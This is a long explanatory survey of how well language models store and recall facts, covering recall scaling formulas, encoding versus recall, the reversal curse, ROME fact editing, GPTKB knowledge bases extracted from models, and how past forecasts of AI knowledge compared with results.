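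Each of the three figures is the capacity that a particular kind of training achieved in models of half a billion parameters or fewer. In each case, capacity grew roughly in proportion to model size. A forecaster can use these figures to estimate, within a factor of about five, how much a larger model could hold, but not to predict which facts it will learn.

### A formula for recall

For *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked 38 models to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. The topics ranged from energy, with 8.6 million works in the OpenAlex catalogue, to school dropout prevention in rural areas, with 32. An automatic service checked whether each reference existed and had the right details, and a language model judged whether it was relevant. The researchers multiplied the two results to get a quality score between 0 and 1.

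They fitted a formula to 16 of the models, with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters:

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19).

*P* is the number of parameters in billions and *S* is the number of works on the topic. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

For a model with 70 billion parameters and a topic with 10,000 works, the sum is 2.73 + 1.84 − 5.19 = −0.62, which gives a quality of 0.35. If the topic has only 1,000 works, the middle term falls to 1.38 and the quality to 0.25. To get back to 0.35, the first term has to rise by 0.46, which takes 10^(0.46/1.48) ≈ 2 times as many parameters, or about 143 billion. So a model has to be about twice as large to do equally well on a topic that is ten times rarer, and between eight and nine times as large for one that is a thousand times rarer.

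We can try the formula on a model that the researchers did not use to fit it, DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters. The formula predicts 0.91 for climate change and 0.56 for rural school dropout, and the actual scores were 0.90 and 0.43. Smith and colleagues calculate that reaching 0.90 on the rural topic would take about 50 trillion parameters. (The rounded constants in the formula above give 33 trillion.)

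Both figures are tens of thousands of times smaller than the 10¹⁸ that Kandpal's group estimated. The tasks differed, and so did the rules for extending the trend. Kandpal's group extended a straight line, while this formula multiplies the odds of a good score by 4.4 for every tenfold increase in size. A formula like this would have greatly overestimated GPT-3's score on Natural Questions, so 50 trillion may well be too low.

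Larger models also correctly cite more obscure work. The median paper among the correct references had 2,419 citations for Llama 3.1 8B and 806 for the version with 405 billion parameters. The smallest Llama model gave nine references for political science, and eight of them were the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula explains 60% of the variation among the 384 combinations of model and topic (R² = 0.599). Size alone explains 42%, and frequency adds 18 percentage points. Part of the rest must come from how developers trained each model, because models of the same size scored differently. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.32 on average, and Qwen3 8B scored 0.05. Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.45, while the older Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.61.

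The number of works on a topic is also a crude measure of how much text about it was in a model's training data. A bigger field has more papers that repeat the famous results, but also more papers for the model to learn. The models could select which references to list, so they could have listed only those they recalled best. The study covers only scholarly references in English, so the constants may be quite different for other facts, such as birthplaces or football clubs.

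The evidence from the full set of 38 models is more limited because some developers keep their models' sizes secret. Smith and colleagues therefore tested only whether quality tended to rise with the number of works, and it did for 37 models. Matthew Smith co-founded the service that checked the references, which is a reason for caution, but his co-authors compared the service's results with human ratings and found 94% agreement, with no fabricated references passed as real.

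In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Bojie Li (2026) found a closer relationship with size alone. Across 93 open models, the logarithm of size explained 91% of the variation in accuracy on about 1,300 factual questions. The comparable figure for average quality in the reference study is 79%. Li's fit probably looks tighter than it should, because he dropped any question that a weaker reference model got right and a stronger one missed. His most useful finding for forecasters is that newer models answered no more questions correctly than older ones of the same size, as far as the test could detect. Small models have become much better at reasoning, but they don't seem to have improved on factual questions.

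### Stored but not recalled

These studies mostly treat a wrong answer as a sign that the model lacks the fact. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to separate facts a model has not stored from facts it has stored but can't recall. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club.

To test whether a model has stored, or "encoded", a fact, the researchers give it the Wikipedia text that precedes the answer, 116 words on average. The model either continues the text or answers a question about what comes next. It has very probably trained on that page, so the text is about as strong a reminder as possible.

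The researchers test whether the model knows the fact by taking the text away and asking four questions. They ask twice, in different words, where Oasis first played, and twice which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk. The model answers each question eight times and passes it if more than half of the gradable answers are right. The researchers count a fact as encoded if the model passes either test with the Wikipedia text, and as known if it passes all four questions without the text.

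The strongest of the 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had encoded 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 26–34% when they had to answer immediately. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts not encoded fell from 85% in the 1-billion-parameter model to 23% in the 27-billion-parameter model, while failures to recall encoded facts became more common.

Popularity also affected recall more than encoding. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of facts from the most-viewed fifth of pages and 94.5% of those from the least-viewed fifth. Of the facts it had encoded, it recalled 85% of the popular ones and 63% of the rare ones. If this is also true of older models, some of the wrong answers that Kandpal's and Mallen's groups counted were about facts the models had encoded.

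The definitions probably explain part of the gap, because a model needs only one pass to count as having encoded a fact but four to count as knowing it. If a model passed each of the four questions 93% of the time, and its failures were independent, it would pass all four only 75% of the time, and a quarter of its facts would count as recall failures.

These results also don't show that models can reliably store facts of every kind, because developers make sure to include even little-read Wikipedia pages in training data. Bojie Li's hardest questions are about computer scientists whose work has 10 to 50 citations, and even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters could not reliably name their field and one real detail of their work.

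### Reasoning and reinforcement learning

When Calderon and colleagues let the models reason before answering, the strongest failed to recall only 11–12% of the facts. Models built for reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but failed to recall without reasoning, compared with 5–20% of the facts they had not encoded. Reasoning helped most where recall was weakest, adding 20 points for Gemini 3 Pro on rare facts and 11 on popular ones.

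None of the questions requires several steps of deduction, so the researchers think reasoning mainly helps a model recall a fact it already knows. Earlier results also suggested this. BART gave more acceptable answers when it first wrote out the relevant passage, and GPT-3 did better on PopQA after writing its own background text. The models may instead use other facts they know to narrow down the answer, and the experiment can't completely rule this out.

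In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) improved recall without any written reasoning. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the rewarded ones more probable. They rewarded three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters for correct answers, then tested them on questions about different facts. On Natural Questions, Llama 3.1 8B rose from 30.2% to 46.4%, and the other two models gained 13 to 14 points.

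The training questions did not cover the facts in the test, so the researchers conclude that the training made stored facts easier to recall. The earlier work on trained prompts for BERT suggests another explanation, that the models learned which answers are common. But ordinary fine-tuning on the same questions should have taught them that too, and it changed scores on Natural Questions by less than 3 points.

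For each question a model got wrong before the training, the researchers also sampled 128 answers from that earlier version of the model and counted how many were right. The trained model answered correctly about 52% of the time when 9 to 16 of those answers were right, and 6–13% of the time when none were. So the training mostly promoted answers that the model already gave occasionally. It made no real difference on SimpleQA, a much harder set of questions, where the three models scored between 3.6% and 5.4% before the training and between 3.9% and 4.7% after it.

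### Wrong answers and declined questions

OpenAI released SimpleQA in late 2024, and it soon became a standard closed-book test. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) introduced a cleaned version with 1,000 questions, removing near-duplicates and checking answers where sources had disagreed. Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* page notes that the original questions were difficult for GPT-4. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) describes another closed-book test, with 2,104 questions that are answerable from Wikipedia but were hard for several open models. Both sets of questions were chosen to be difficult for particular models, so a score on either is a poor measure of how often a model is wrong in everyday use.

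A single score also doesn't show whether a model declines to answer or answers incorrectly when it doesn't know. In December 2025, GPT-5 got 55.7% of the questions right on Google's benchmark and declined to answer 13%, according to Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*. It was right on 64.3% of the questions it attempted, so it answered about 31% of all the questions incorrectly. OpenAI has released stronger models since, so these are not current error rates.

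If GPT-5 had guessed on the questions it declined and got one in five right, its accuracy would have risen to about 58%, but its wrong answers would also have risen, from 31% to 42% of all questions. It would have ranked higher on accuracy, although most users would probably prefer the model that declined. Declining also makes it harder to measure what a model has stored. Bojie Li estimates that cautious models can score tens of percentage points lower because they decline questions they could have answered.

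## Whether language models replaced knowledge bases

In 2019 Petroni and colleagues suggested that language models might become an alternative to knowledge bases that software extracts from text. Read literally, the forecast has come true. By 2026 researchers had extracted databases from commercial models, and these were larger and more accurate than the earlier ones extracted from text. But models have not replaced knowledge bases altogether, which was the broader hope.

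One reason is that a knowledge base does several jobs. The table lists six and shows how well a language model does each without outside help.

| What a knowledge base provides | Example | Language model on its own |
|---|---|---|
| The same answer each time | Dante's birthplace is always Florence | Varies with wording and chance |
| Complete lists | Every recorded work by Dante | Partial lists with errors |
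| Inverse queries | Everyone recorded as born in Florence | Often fails, even on facts it can recall the other way round |
| Edits that take effect | Correcting Dante's birthplace | Works for single facts, but related facts often don't follow |
| A source for each fact | The document that gives the birthplace | None |
| An empty result when a fact is missing | No birthplace recorded | Sometimes, but often an invented answer |

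In exchange, a model accepts questions in ordinary language, and nobody has to decide in advance which relations it will cover.

### Repeated answers and complete lists

Elazar's group found that BERT often changed its answer when researchers reworded a question. Newer models can also give different answers to the same question. Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini 100 times for facts about Vannevar Bush, the American engineer. It returned about 21 facts in 52 of the runs and about 38 in another 32. Even among the 52 shorter lists, the average overlap was about two thirds, though some of the differences were only in wording.

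Lists are harder than single answers because a model can leave out correct items or add wrong ones. Veseli, Razniewski and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Knowledge Base Completion Potential of GPT*, tested GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on facts drawn at random from Wikidata, so most of the subjects were obscure. For diplomatic relations, one of the three models found 62% of the recorded partners, but only 36% of its answers were right. Another found only 17% of the partners, but 70% of its answers were right. Wikidata is incomplete, so some answers marked wrong may have been correct.

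### The reversal curse

A database that stores the triple (Dante, born in, Florence) can answer both where Dante was born and who was born in Florence. LAMA tested only the first kind of question. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a model that learns a fact in one direction can also use it in the other.

"The Reversal Curse" fine-tuned GPT-3 on sentences about invented celebrities, whom the model could not have read about before. For 30 of the facts, the description always came first, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". For another 30, the name came first. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings, always in the same order. The training text also included other invented celebrities whose facts appeared in both orders, to give the model a chance to learn that such sentences can be reversed.

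When the largest GPT-3 had learned facts with the description first, it gave the right name for a description 96.7% of the time, but the right description for a name only 0.1% of the time. For facts learned with the name first, it scored 50.0% when the question followed the training order and 0.0% when the order was reversed. For these facts, the model assigned the right name no higher a probability than a random one, so there was no sign of a weak memory that a better prompt might have brought out. Larger models did no better, and neither did a model trained on a much larger set of facts.

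The failure affects facts a model learns in training. A model can easily name the composer of "Abyssal Melodies" if the prompt states that Uriah Hawthorne composed it.

Berglund and colleagues also tested GPT-4 with questions about real people. It could name a parent for 79% of 1,000 celebrities, including Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer. But when they used the 1,573 child-parent pairs it had produced to ask for the parent's famous child, it succeeded only 33% of the time, even though one right answer in ten attempts counted as a success. This is weaker evidence than the first experiment because people write far more about Tom Cruise than about his mother, and models do worse on questions about little-known subjects. GPT-4 may also have learned to avoid questions about private individuals.

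The strongest reply is that the problem comes from training models to predict the next word, as GPT-3 and Llama were. If every training sentence about Uriah Hawthorne's work begins with his name, the model never has to predict his name from his work. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, which was trained with a different objective, scored about 80% on a reversed task where Llama scored 0%. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) fine-tuned BERT-large on invented celebrities, with half of the facts shown in both directions. The model correctly answered 86.4% of the reversed questions about the other half. BERT, which started the discussion of language models as knowledge bases, is therefore much less prone to the curse than the models that succeeded it.

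But this success disappeared when Coda-Forno and colleagues always left the name that came first visible, so that BERT never had to predict it. They also found that the network's internal vectors for a fact and its reverse were far apart. The network seems to store a separate entry for each direction, while a database needs only one entry for both.

Developers can also change the training text. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) greatly improved reversed answers by training models on each text twice, once forwards and once with the words in reverse order but names kept intact. They argue that ordinary training on trillions of words would not be enough, because rare facts may still appear in only one order. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) found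 a less demanding remedy, which was to add sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice" that contain no information about whom Alice married. A model with a billion parameters then answered about 50% of reversed questions, up from almost none. This suggests that next-word models can sometimes reverse a fact without seeing it reversed, though 50% is still far below a database's accuracy.

Some reversals are not valid. "Dante is a poet" does not imply that any given poet is Dante. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) therefore defines the test using a relation and its inverse, such as "parent of" and "child of", instead of swapping the ends of a sentence.

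### Editing a fact with ROME

Petroni and colleagues listed being "easy to extend to more data" as an advantage of language models, but further training is a clumsy way to correct one fact. In 2022 Meng, Bau and colleagues proposed a more direct way to do this, ROME (rank-one model editing), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*.

"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" first looked for where a model retrieves a fact. The researchers gave the model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and added noise to the vectors for the subject, so that it no longer answered "Seattle". They then restored the original internal vectors one at a time to see which ones brought the answer back. Restoring the outputs of feed-forward layers in the middle of the network, at the last token of the subject's name, had a large effect.

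ROME edits one of these layers. The layer's last step multiplies a list of numbers, *k*, by a table of parameters, *W*, to produce an output *v* = *Wk*. Meng and colleagues treat *k* as a key that identifies the subject and *v* as the stored information about it. To change Dante's birthplace to Rome, ROME takes three steps:

1. It runs several short texts ending in "Dante" through the model and averages the resulting keys to get *k\**.
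2. It searches for an output *v\** that makes the model complete "Dante was born in" with "Rome", with a penalty for changing the model's general description of Dante.
3. It changes the table so that *k\** now produces *v\**:

W_new = W + (v* − Wk*) uᵀ / (uᵀk*), where u = C⁻¹k*.

The matrix *C* summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text, and including it keeps the disturbance to other facts small. The edit moves the layer's output for any key *k* by *s* × (*v\** − *Wk\**), where *s* = uᵀk / uᵀk\*. Dante's own key has an *s* of 1, so if Boccaccio's key has an *s* of 0.1, the output for Boccaccio moves by a tenth as much.

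The small shift caused by one edit may do no harm, but the shifts from repeated edits add up. In *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024), Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli edited models repeatedly with ROME and a related method. The models gradually lost earlier edits and some of their other abilities, then deteriorated abruptly.

The formula may also explain why ROME's edits work in only one direction. The question "Which poets were born in Rome?" does not contain the name "Dante", so it doesn't produce the key that the edit changed. Berglund and colleagues cite this one-way effect as further evidence for the reversal curse.

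Changing one fact often requires changing others. If a model is edited to record that Jack Depp is Johnny Depp's son, it should also identify Lily-Rose Depp as Jack's sister. Cohen, Biran and colleagues tested thousands of such cases in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) and found that the main editing methods did not change related facts consistently. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better. If a database stores only who is whose parent, it can find siblings by looking up people with the same parents, so one edit updates both answers. If it stores siblings separately, someone has to update those entries too.

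### Filling the gaps in Wikidata

Veseli and colleagues got useful results from a modest use of language models, filling gaps in an existing database. None of the GPT models they tested was accurate enough when they kept every answer, with average precision of 53% at best. So they kept only answers GPT-3 had given a high probability, and looked at gaps in 16 relations where it did well. They estimated that GPT-3 could add 27 million facts to Wikidata at about 90% precision for $168,000, or about 0.7 cents per fact. An earlier estimate for automatic extraction was slightly higher, at 1 cent per fact.

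Three relations make up 96% of those 27 million facts: the language a work is written in, the languages a person speaks, and a person's native language. A model can often guess these from a name or title, as BERT did with French-sounding actors. GPT-3 did far worse on relations that are harder to guess. Human checkers accepted 24% of its confident answers about who owns something and 14% of those about capitals. Wikidata already has the well-known capitals, so the missing ones are those of obscure places.

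A search engine might use a correct guess, but Veseli and colleagues note that Wikidata generally discourages statistical inference, and its editors want a reference that readers can check. Precision of 90% is also below the standard of some large databases. The makers of YAGO, a database built largely from Wikipedia, validated its accuracy at over 95%, and Google reportedly held back an automatically built database partly because it fell short of 99%.

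The study also tested whether a model could learn not to answer when it was unsure, by including examples in the prompt where the right response was "Don't know". These examples helped with some relations and hurt others, with no clear pattern. The share of native languages GPT-3 could supply at 95% precision rose from 22% to 56%, but the share of spoken languages it could supply at 90% precision fell from 47% to 4%.

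### Writing out a model's knowledge

A more ambitious idea is to turn everything a model knows into a database. Despite its title, *Language Models are Open Knowledge Graphs* (Wang, Liu and Song, 2020) describes a method that needs a text to read. It runs a model such as GPT-2 over a Wikipedia sentence, picks two names or noun phrases, and uses the model's attention weights (how strongly it connects each word to the others) to choose the words that link them. From "Dylan is a songwriter" it extracts (Dylan, is, songwriter). Measured against Wikidata, its best version had a precision of 31% and found 17% of the facts, while an established extraction tool had a precision of 23% and found 13%. These results show that a language model can help extract facts from text, but they provide little evidence about what it can recall.

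Hu's group built GPTKB without using source text. They started by asking GPT-4o-mini for facts about Vannevar Bush in the form of triples. The model then picked out the named things in its answers, such as MIT, and the program asked it for facts about each of those, repeating the process with each new set of answers. *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* (2025) calls this "knowledge crawling", by analogy with a search engine following links. The first run took 27 hours. The group has since repeated the crawl with stronger models, in *GPTKB v1.5* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) and *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026), which introduced GPTKB 2.0.

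| | GPTKB (2024) | GPTKB v1.5 (2025) | GPTKB 2.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main source of facts | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.1 |
| Facts | 101 million | 100 million | 38.4 million |
| Entities | 2.9 million | 6.1 million | 1.6 million |
| Judged true | 31% | 75% | 92.8% |
| Cost | $3,500 | $14,000 | $6,992 |

Language models produced the accuracy figures by comparing samples of the facts with web search results. In the first version, another 61% of facts were plausible but not confirmed, so the true accuracy was probably well above 31%. People who checked 200 facts from GPTKB 2.0 judged 94.5% to be true.

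Part of the latest improvement comes from a change in the test. The judge could read the short description that GPTKB 2.0 attaches to each entity. Without the descriptions, the share judged true fell to 80%, which is probably the fairer figure to compare with v1.5's 75%. *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues, 2025) describes 75% as much better than earlier databases extracted from text, but clearly worse than those curated by people. NELL and ReVerb, the best known of the earlier text-based databases, held 12 and 15 million facts.

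GPTKB 2.0 was also cheap to build, at about $0.0002 per true fact, compared with $0.01 to $0.15 for earlier automatic projects. The $0.0002 counts only what the researchers paid OpenAI to run the models, not their own time.

### What the extracted databases reveal

Once the facts are in a database, researchers can check them against one another. In the first GPTKB, only 8,000 of 318,000 statements about spouses (about 2.5%) had a matching statement in the other direction. In v1.5, 16% did. Some matches could be missing because the program never sent the model the right question, so Ghosh and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 directly for 100 of the missing matches. It gave the right spouse 9% of the time, gave no answer 13% of the time, and made up an answer in the remaining cases. This is the reversal curse, or something very like it, in a model that OpenAI released two years after GPT-4.

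The same test shows how often a model invents an entry it should leave blank. During the first crawl, GPT-4o-mini returned nothing for about half of the 5.8 million names it was asked about. But it also produced characters called Officer K.I.T.T. XV and Officer K.I.T.T. XVI, who seem not to exist, and a database built this way stores them like any other entry.

Ambiguous names such as "Munich", which can mean a city or a film, cause trouble here as they did in the older pipelines. To build GPTKB 2.0, the researchers had a model compare each new name with similar entries already in the database and decide whether it referred to one of them. This merged 2.3 million names into 1.6 million entities and kept apart 309 different entries called "Faculty of Law". A query for members of the eurozone returned 365 results without this step and 30 with it. The correct number was 21.

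The lack of a fixed schema also has mixed effects. The first GPTKB includes 24,000 facts about people's hobbies and 84,000 about art styles, two relations that Wikidata does not have. About 37% of the entities in GPTKB 2.0 are missing from Wikidata, and human checkers could confirm that about nine in ten of those exist. But the first crawl also produced 788,000 relation names, including "instanceOf", "InstanceOf" and "isA" for the same relation. GPTKB 2.0 still has a relation called "distanceToDresden", so someone looking for the distance between two other cities would have to guess the relation's name.

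### Models and databases together in 2026

The method behind GPTKB 2.0 resembles the old extraction pipeline, except that language models do each step and the facts come from a model's parameters instead of a document. In the researchers' tests, the small model GPT-5-mini recognised names with 96% accuracy and linked them with 99% accuracy, two steps whose errors had compounded in earlier pipelines.

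Models also make the finished database easier to use. *GPTKB 2.0* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) describes a website where a user can ask "What is Budapest known for?" in plain English. An AI agent finds the entry for Budapest and the relation "notable for", writes a formal query and runs it. The user can inspect each step. *GPTKB Studio* (Giordano, Hu and Razniewski, 2026), released in November, lets anyone choose a topic and a model, build such a database from that model, then browse or download it.

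A database can also answer questions about everything it stores. When Ghosh and colleagues asked ChatGPT how many people it knew, it replied that it didn't "know" any, while a query on v1.5 counted 1.2 million.

Neither arrangement supplies evidence that a fact is true. The GPTKB 2.0 website shows how the program reached each fact and the candidate entries for each name, but it doesn't show a document that supports the fact. The database is also fixed at the point when the model's training ended. Updating it means running the process again with a newer model or building a separate system to find and replace old facts. Retrieval-augmented models handle both problems better, but their facts come from the pages they read.

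### The case on each side

Someone who thinks models have replaced knowledge bases can point out that most people wanted answers to questions like where Dante was born, not triples. They can now get those answers from a model by asking in their own words, and can also ask about hobbies or art styles that no database designer planned for. People who do want triples can get tens of millions of them from a model in a few months for less than $7,000. Models can also use search to get things they lack, such as sources and current information.

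The opposing case is that if a model has to search to give a source or keep up with the news, its parameters are not serving as a knowledge base. Hu's group had to write a model's facts into an ordinary database before anyone could count them, query them in both directions or find their contradictions. The resulting database has 38 million facts, while Wikidata has about 1.6 billion, although many of those are routine records about scholarly articles.

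The argument that language models replaced knowledge bases is stronger than the opposing one for people who just want an answer, but weaker for people who must maintain facts or are responsible for their accuracy. The term "knowledge base" obscured this difference because it covered both broad, easily accessible knowledge and support for reliable lists, inverse queries, edits and sources. Language models provided the broad coverage and easy access. LAMA tested only whether a model could supply one missing word, so even a perfect score would not have shown whether models would also provide the other features.

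## How recorded forecasts of machine knowledge compare with results

Petroni and colleagues did not say when language models might replace databases, or what score would show that they could. Other people gave dates and numbers for what machines would know. Machine-learning researchers answered surveys starting in 2016, and forecasters competed from 2021 to predict scores on a broad exam. They mostly expected slower progress on tests of knowledge than occurred.

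### What the 2016 survey asked

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey of researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. The survey ran in May and June 2016, and 352 researchers replied, 21% of those invited. Respondents were asked when AI would reach various milestones, and each saw only a few of the 32. Three of the 32 concerned factual questions.

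| Milestone | Example question | Respondents | Median forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer any easily googled factoid question better than an expert, having found the answer on the internet | How many species of lizard live in Great Britain? | 46 | 7.2 years (2023) |
| The same for open-ended factual questions | When does home insurance cover a new roof? | 38 | 9.8 years (2026) |
| Give good answers to factual questions with no definite answer | Is the thylacine extinct? | 47 | 10 years (2026) |

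The first two milestones imply that the machine looks the answer up, and they allow the human expert to use the internet too. The last doesn't mention the internet. None of the 32 milestones was about answering questions from memory alone. Grace and colleagues developed their questions by interviewing machine-learning researchers, so the omission suggests that few people in the field thought of closed-book answering as a goal. This is weak evidence, because any list of 32 milestones leaves out a lot.

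Whether the 2023 date was right depends on how strictly one reads "any". Microsoft launched a version of Bing that year that could search the web and answer in ordinary sentences, which is roughly what the first milestone describes. But on a strict reading, a single easily googled question that an expert answered better would show that the milestone had not been reached.

The dates are also less precise than they look. Half the respondents named the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of success, and the other half gave the chance of success by each of three fixed years. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's three points, averaged the curves, and took the year in which the average reached 50%. The two versions of the question should give the same answer, but in a later round, people who named years expected machines to outperform humans at every task in 17 years, while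 the answers of those who named probabilities implied 34 years.

### How the dates moved

In 2019, researchers again surveyed people who had answered in 2016. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) highlights the change in the forecast date for an AI-written bestselling novel, which moved from 2059 to 2034. The paper suggests that BERT and similar models may have caused the change. The original report had given 2049 for the same milestone, so the shift was 25 or 15 years, depending on the starting date used.

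The largest round took place in autumn 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) received answers from 2,778 researchers and asked again about all 32 milestones from the 2022 round. The forecast dates moved earlier for 21 milestones and later for 11, and the average date moved one year earlier. Because a year had also passed, the average predicted wait shrank by two years.

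The forecast for machines outperforming people at every task changed much more unevenly. It was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. It moved only one year earlier during the six years when BERT, LAMA, T5 and GPT-3 appeared, then 13 years earlier in the following year. Perhaps researchers gave more weight to a chatbot they had used themselves than to several years of published scores. But GPT-4 was much more capable than GPT-3, so a large change in 2023 may have been reasonable.

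### Forecasting scores on MMLU

A forecast of a test score is easier to check than a forecast that machines will answer "any" question. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, used the platform Hypermind to commission forecasts of the best MMLU score as of 30 June in each of the next four years. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Metaculus, another forecasting platform, later ran the same questions. Under the rules in its *MMLU SOTA in 2023-2025*, a score counted only if the model had not trained specifically on MMLU data and its developer had published the result in a paper or through an official channel.

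| Score on 30 June | Median forecast | When and where recorded | Best published score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 57.1% | August 2021, Hypermind | 67.5% |
| 2023 | 72.5% | July 2022, Hypermind | 86.4% |
| 2024 | about 90% | August 2023, Metaculus | about 90% |

The 2022 result, from DeepMind's Chinchilla, was outside the range the forecasters had given a 90% chance. The miss may be partly due to the platform, which limited how wide a range they could enter, and to the small prizes, which averaged about $80 per person for all four years of MMLU forecasts. But when the forecasters tried again in 2022, knowing their earlier forecasts had been too low, their new ones were too low by an even larger margin.

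Steinhardt had pointed out in July 2022 that 72.5% looked too low. By his estimate, just combining the strengths of two existing models would give 74.2%. The actual 2023 score fell at the 66th percentile of his own published forecast, meaning he had given a 34% chance to a higher score. The Metaculus forecasters did slightly better. Steinhardt had correctly expected most of the gain to come from general improvements to language models, and had given retrieval only a 20% chance of contributing. GPT-4 set the 2023 record with five worked examples in its prompt and no retrieval.

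Forecasts recorded just before a question closes can look much more impressive than they are. The final median on Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art accuracy on the Massive Multitask dataset* was 86.6%, almost exactly GPT-4's score of 86.4%. But OpenAI had published that score in March 2023, so by June the forecasters mostly had to judge whether anyone would beat it. In a longer-running question, isinlor's *AI competence in diverse fields of expertise* (2020), forecasters predicted when AI would reach a set standard on MMLU. Their last forecast was for 18 August 2025, only two months off the actual resolution date of 20 June 2025, but that reveals little about what they believed in 2020.

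Some of the results forecasters were trying to predict already existed but had not been published. One participant in the 2022 contests skipped the MMLU question after learning GPT-4's score many months before the public did. Everyone else was partly predicting what a company had already built and when it would announce it.

In a separate 2022 tournament, specialists and superforecasters (people with strong records of forecasting many kinds of events) estimated how likely various MMLU scores were by 2024. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, specialists had given the eventual outcome a probability of 25% and superforecasters 7.2%. Specialist knowledge evidently helped here, though both groups had expected lower scores.

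By 2025, MMLU scores were barely rising. The leaderboard LLM Stats lists 91.8% for OpenAI's o1, released in late 2024, and 92.5% for GPT-5, which came out after the last forecasting date. MMLU also tests reasoning as well as factual knowledge, and small models have become better at reasoning without seeming to know more facts. Better reasoning therefore probably accounts for part of the improvement that forecasters failed to predict.

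### The virology test

In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 superforecasters when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. The test covers problems that come up in laboratory work.

Most of them expected this to happen after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. Individual virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, and o3 scored 43.8%, as *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports. (The average individual is an easier standard to beat than the best team.)

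An error of more than five years on an event only months away suggests that the participants misjudged what models could already do, as well as how fast they would improve. That mistake would be understandable because the test was new and, unlike the MMLU forecasters, they had no series of published scores to extend.

### Smooth losses and sudden jumps

Some researchers doubt that anyone could reliably forecast specific abilities. According to *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, developers have good reason to build larger models because they can count on a lower loss, and useful abilities keep appearing as the loss falls. But they can't tell in advance which abilities a model will have, which makes the consequences of releasing it hard to foresee.

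Arithmetic is the standard example of an ability that improves sharply with model size. When GPT-3's makers tested it on three-digit addition, the version with 13 billion parameters was right about 8% of the time and the full version, with 175 billion, about 80%. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, by Jason Wei and colleagues, defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would not predict it. One of its examples was MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, on which models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 70 billion or more did much better.

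In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps come from how researchers score answers. Exact match gives no credit for a nearly right answer, so a model can improve for a long time before its score rises.

Suppose the right answer to a question has five words, and each tenfold increase in a model's size raises its chance of getting any one word right by 15 percentage points. If the words are independent, the chance of getting all five right is the chance of getting one right, raised to the fifth power. The smallest model in this invented example has a 0.35 chance of getting each word right, so its chance of getting all five right is 0.35⁵ ≈ 0.005.

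| Parameters | Each word right | All five words right |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 35% | 0.5% |
| 1 billion | 50% | 3% |
| 10 billion | 65% | 12% |
| 100 billion | 80% | 33% |
| 1 trillion | 95% | 77% |

The middle column rises in a straight line, while most of the rise in the last column comes in the final two steps. On a test of 100 questions, the smallest model would have a 59% chance of scoring zero, and a researcher who saw that score might conclude that the model completely lacked the ability.

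The choice of measure also changes the forecast. A forecaster who had tested only the three smallest models and extended their exact-match scores by the latest gain, about 8.5 points per step, would predict 29% for the largest. By extending the per-word scores instead, the same forecaster would predict 95% per word, and therefore 77% for whole answers, which is correct.

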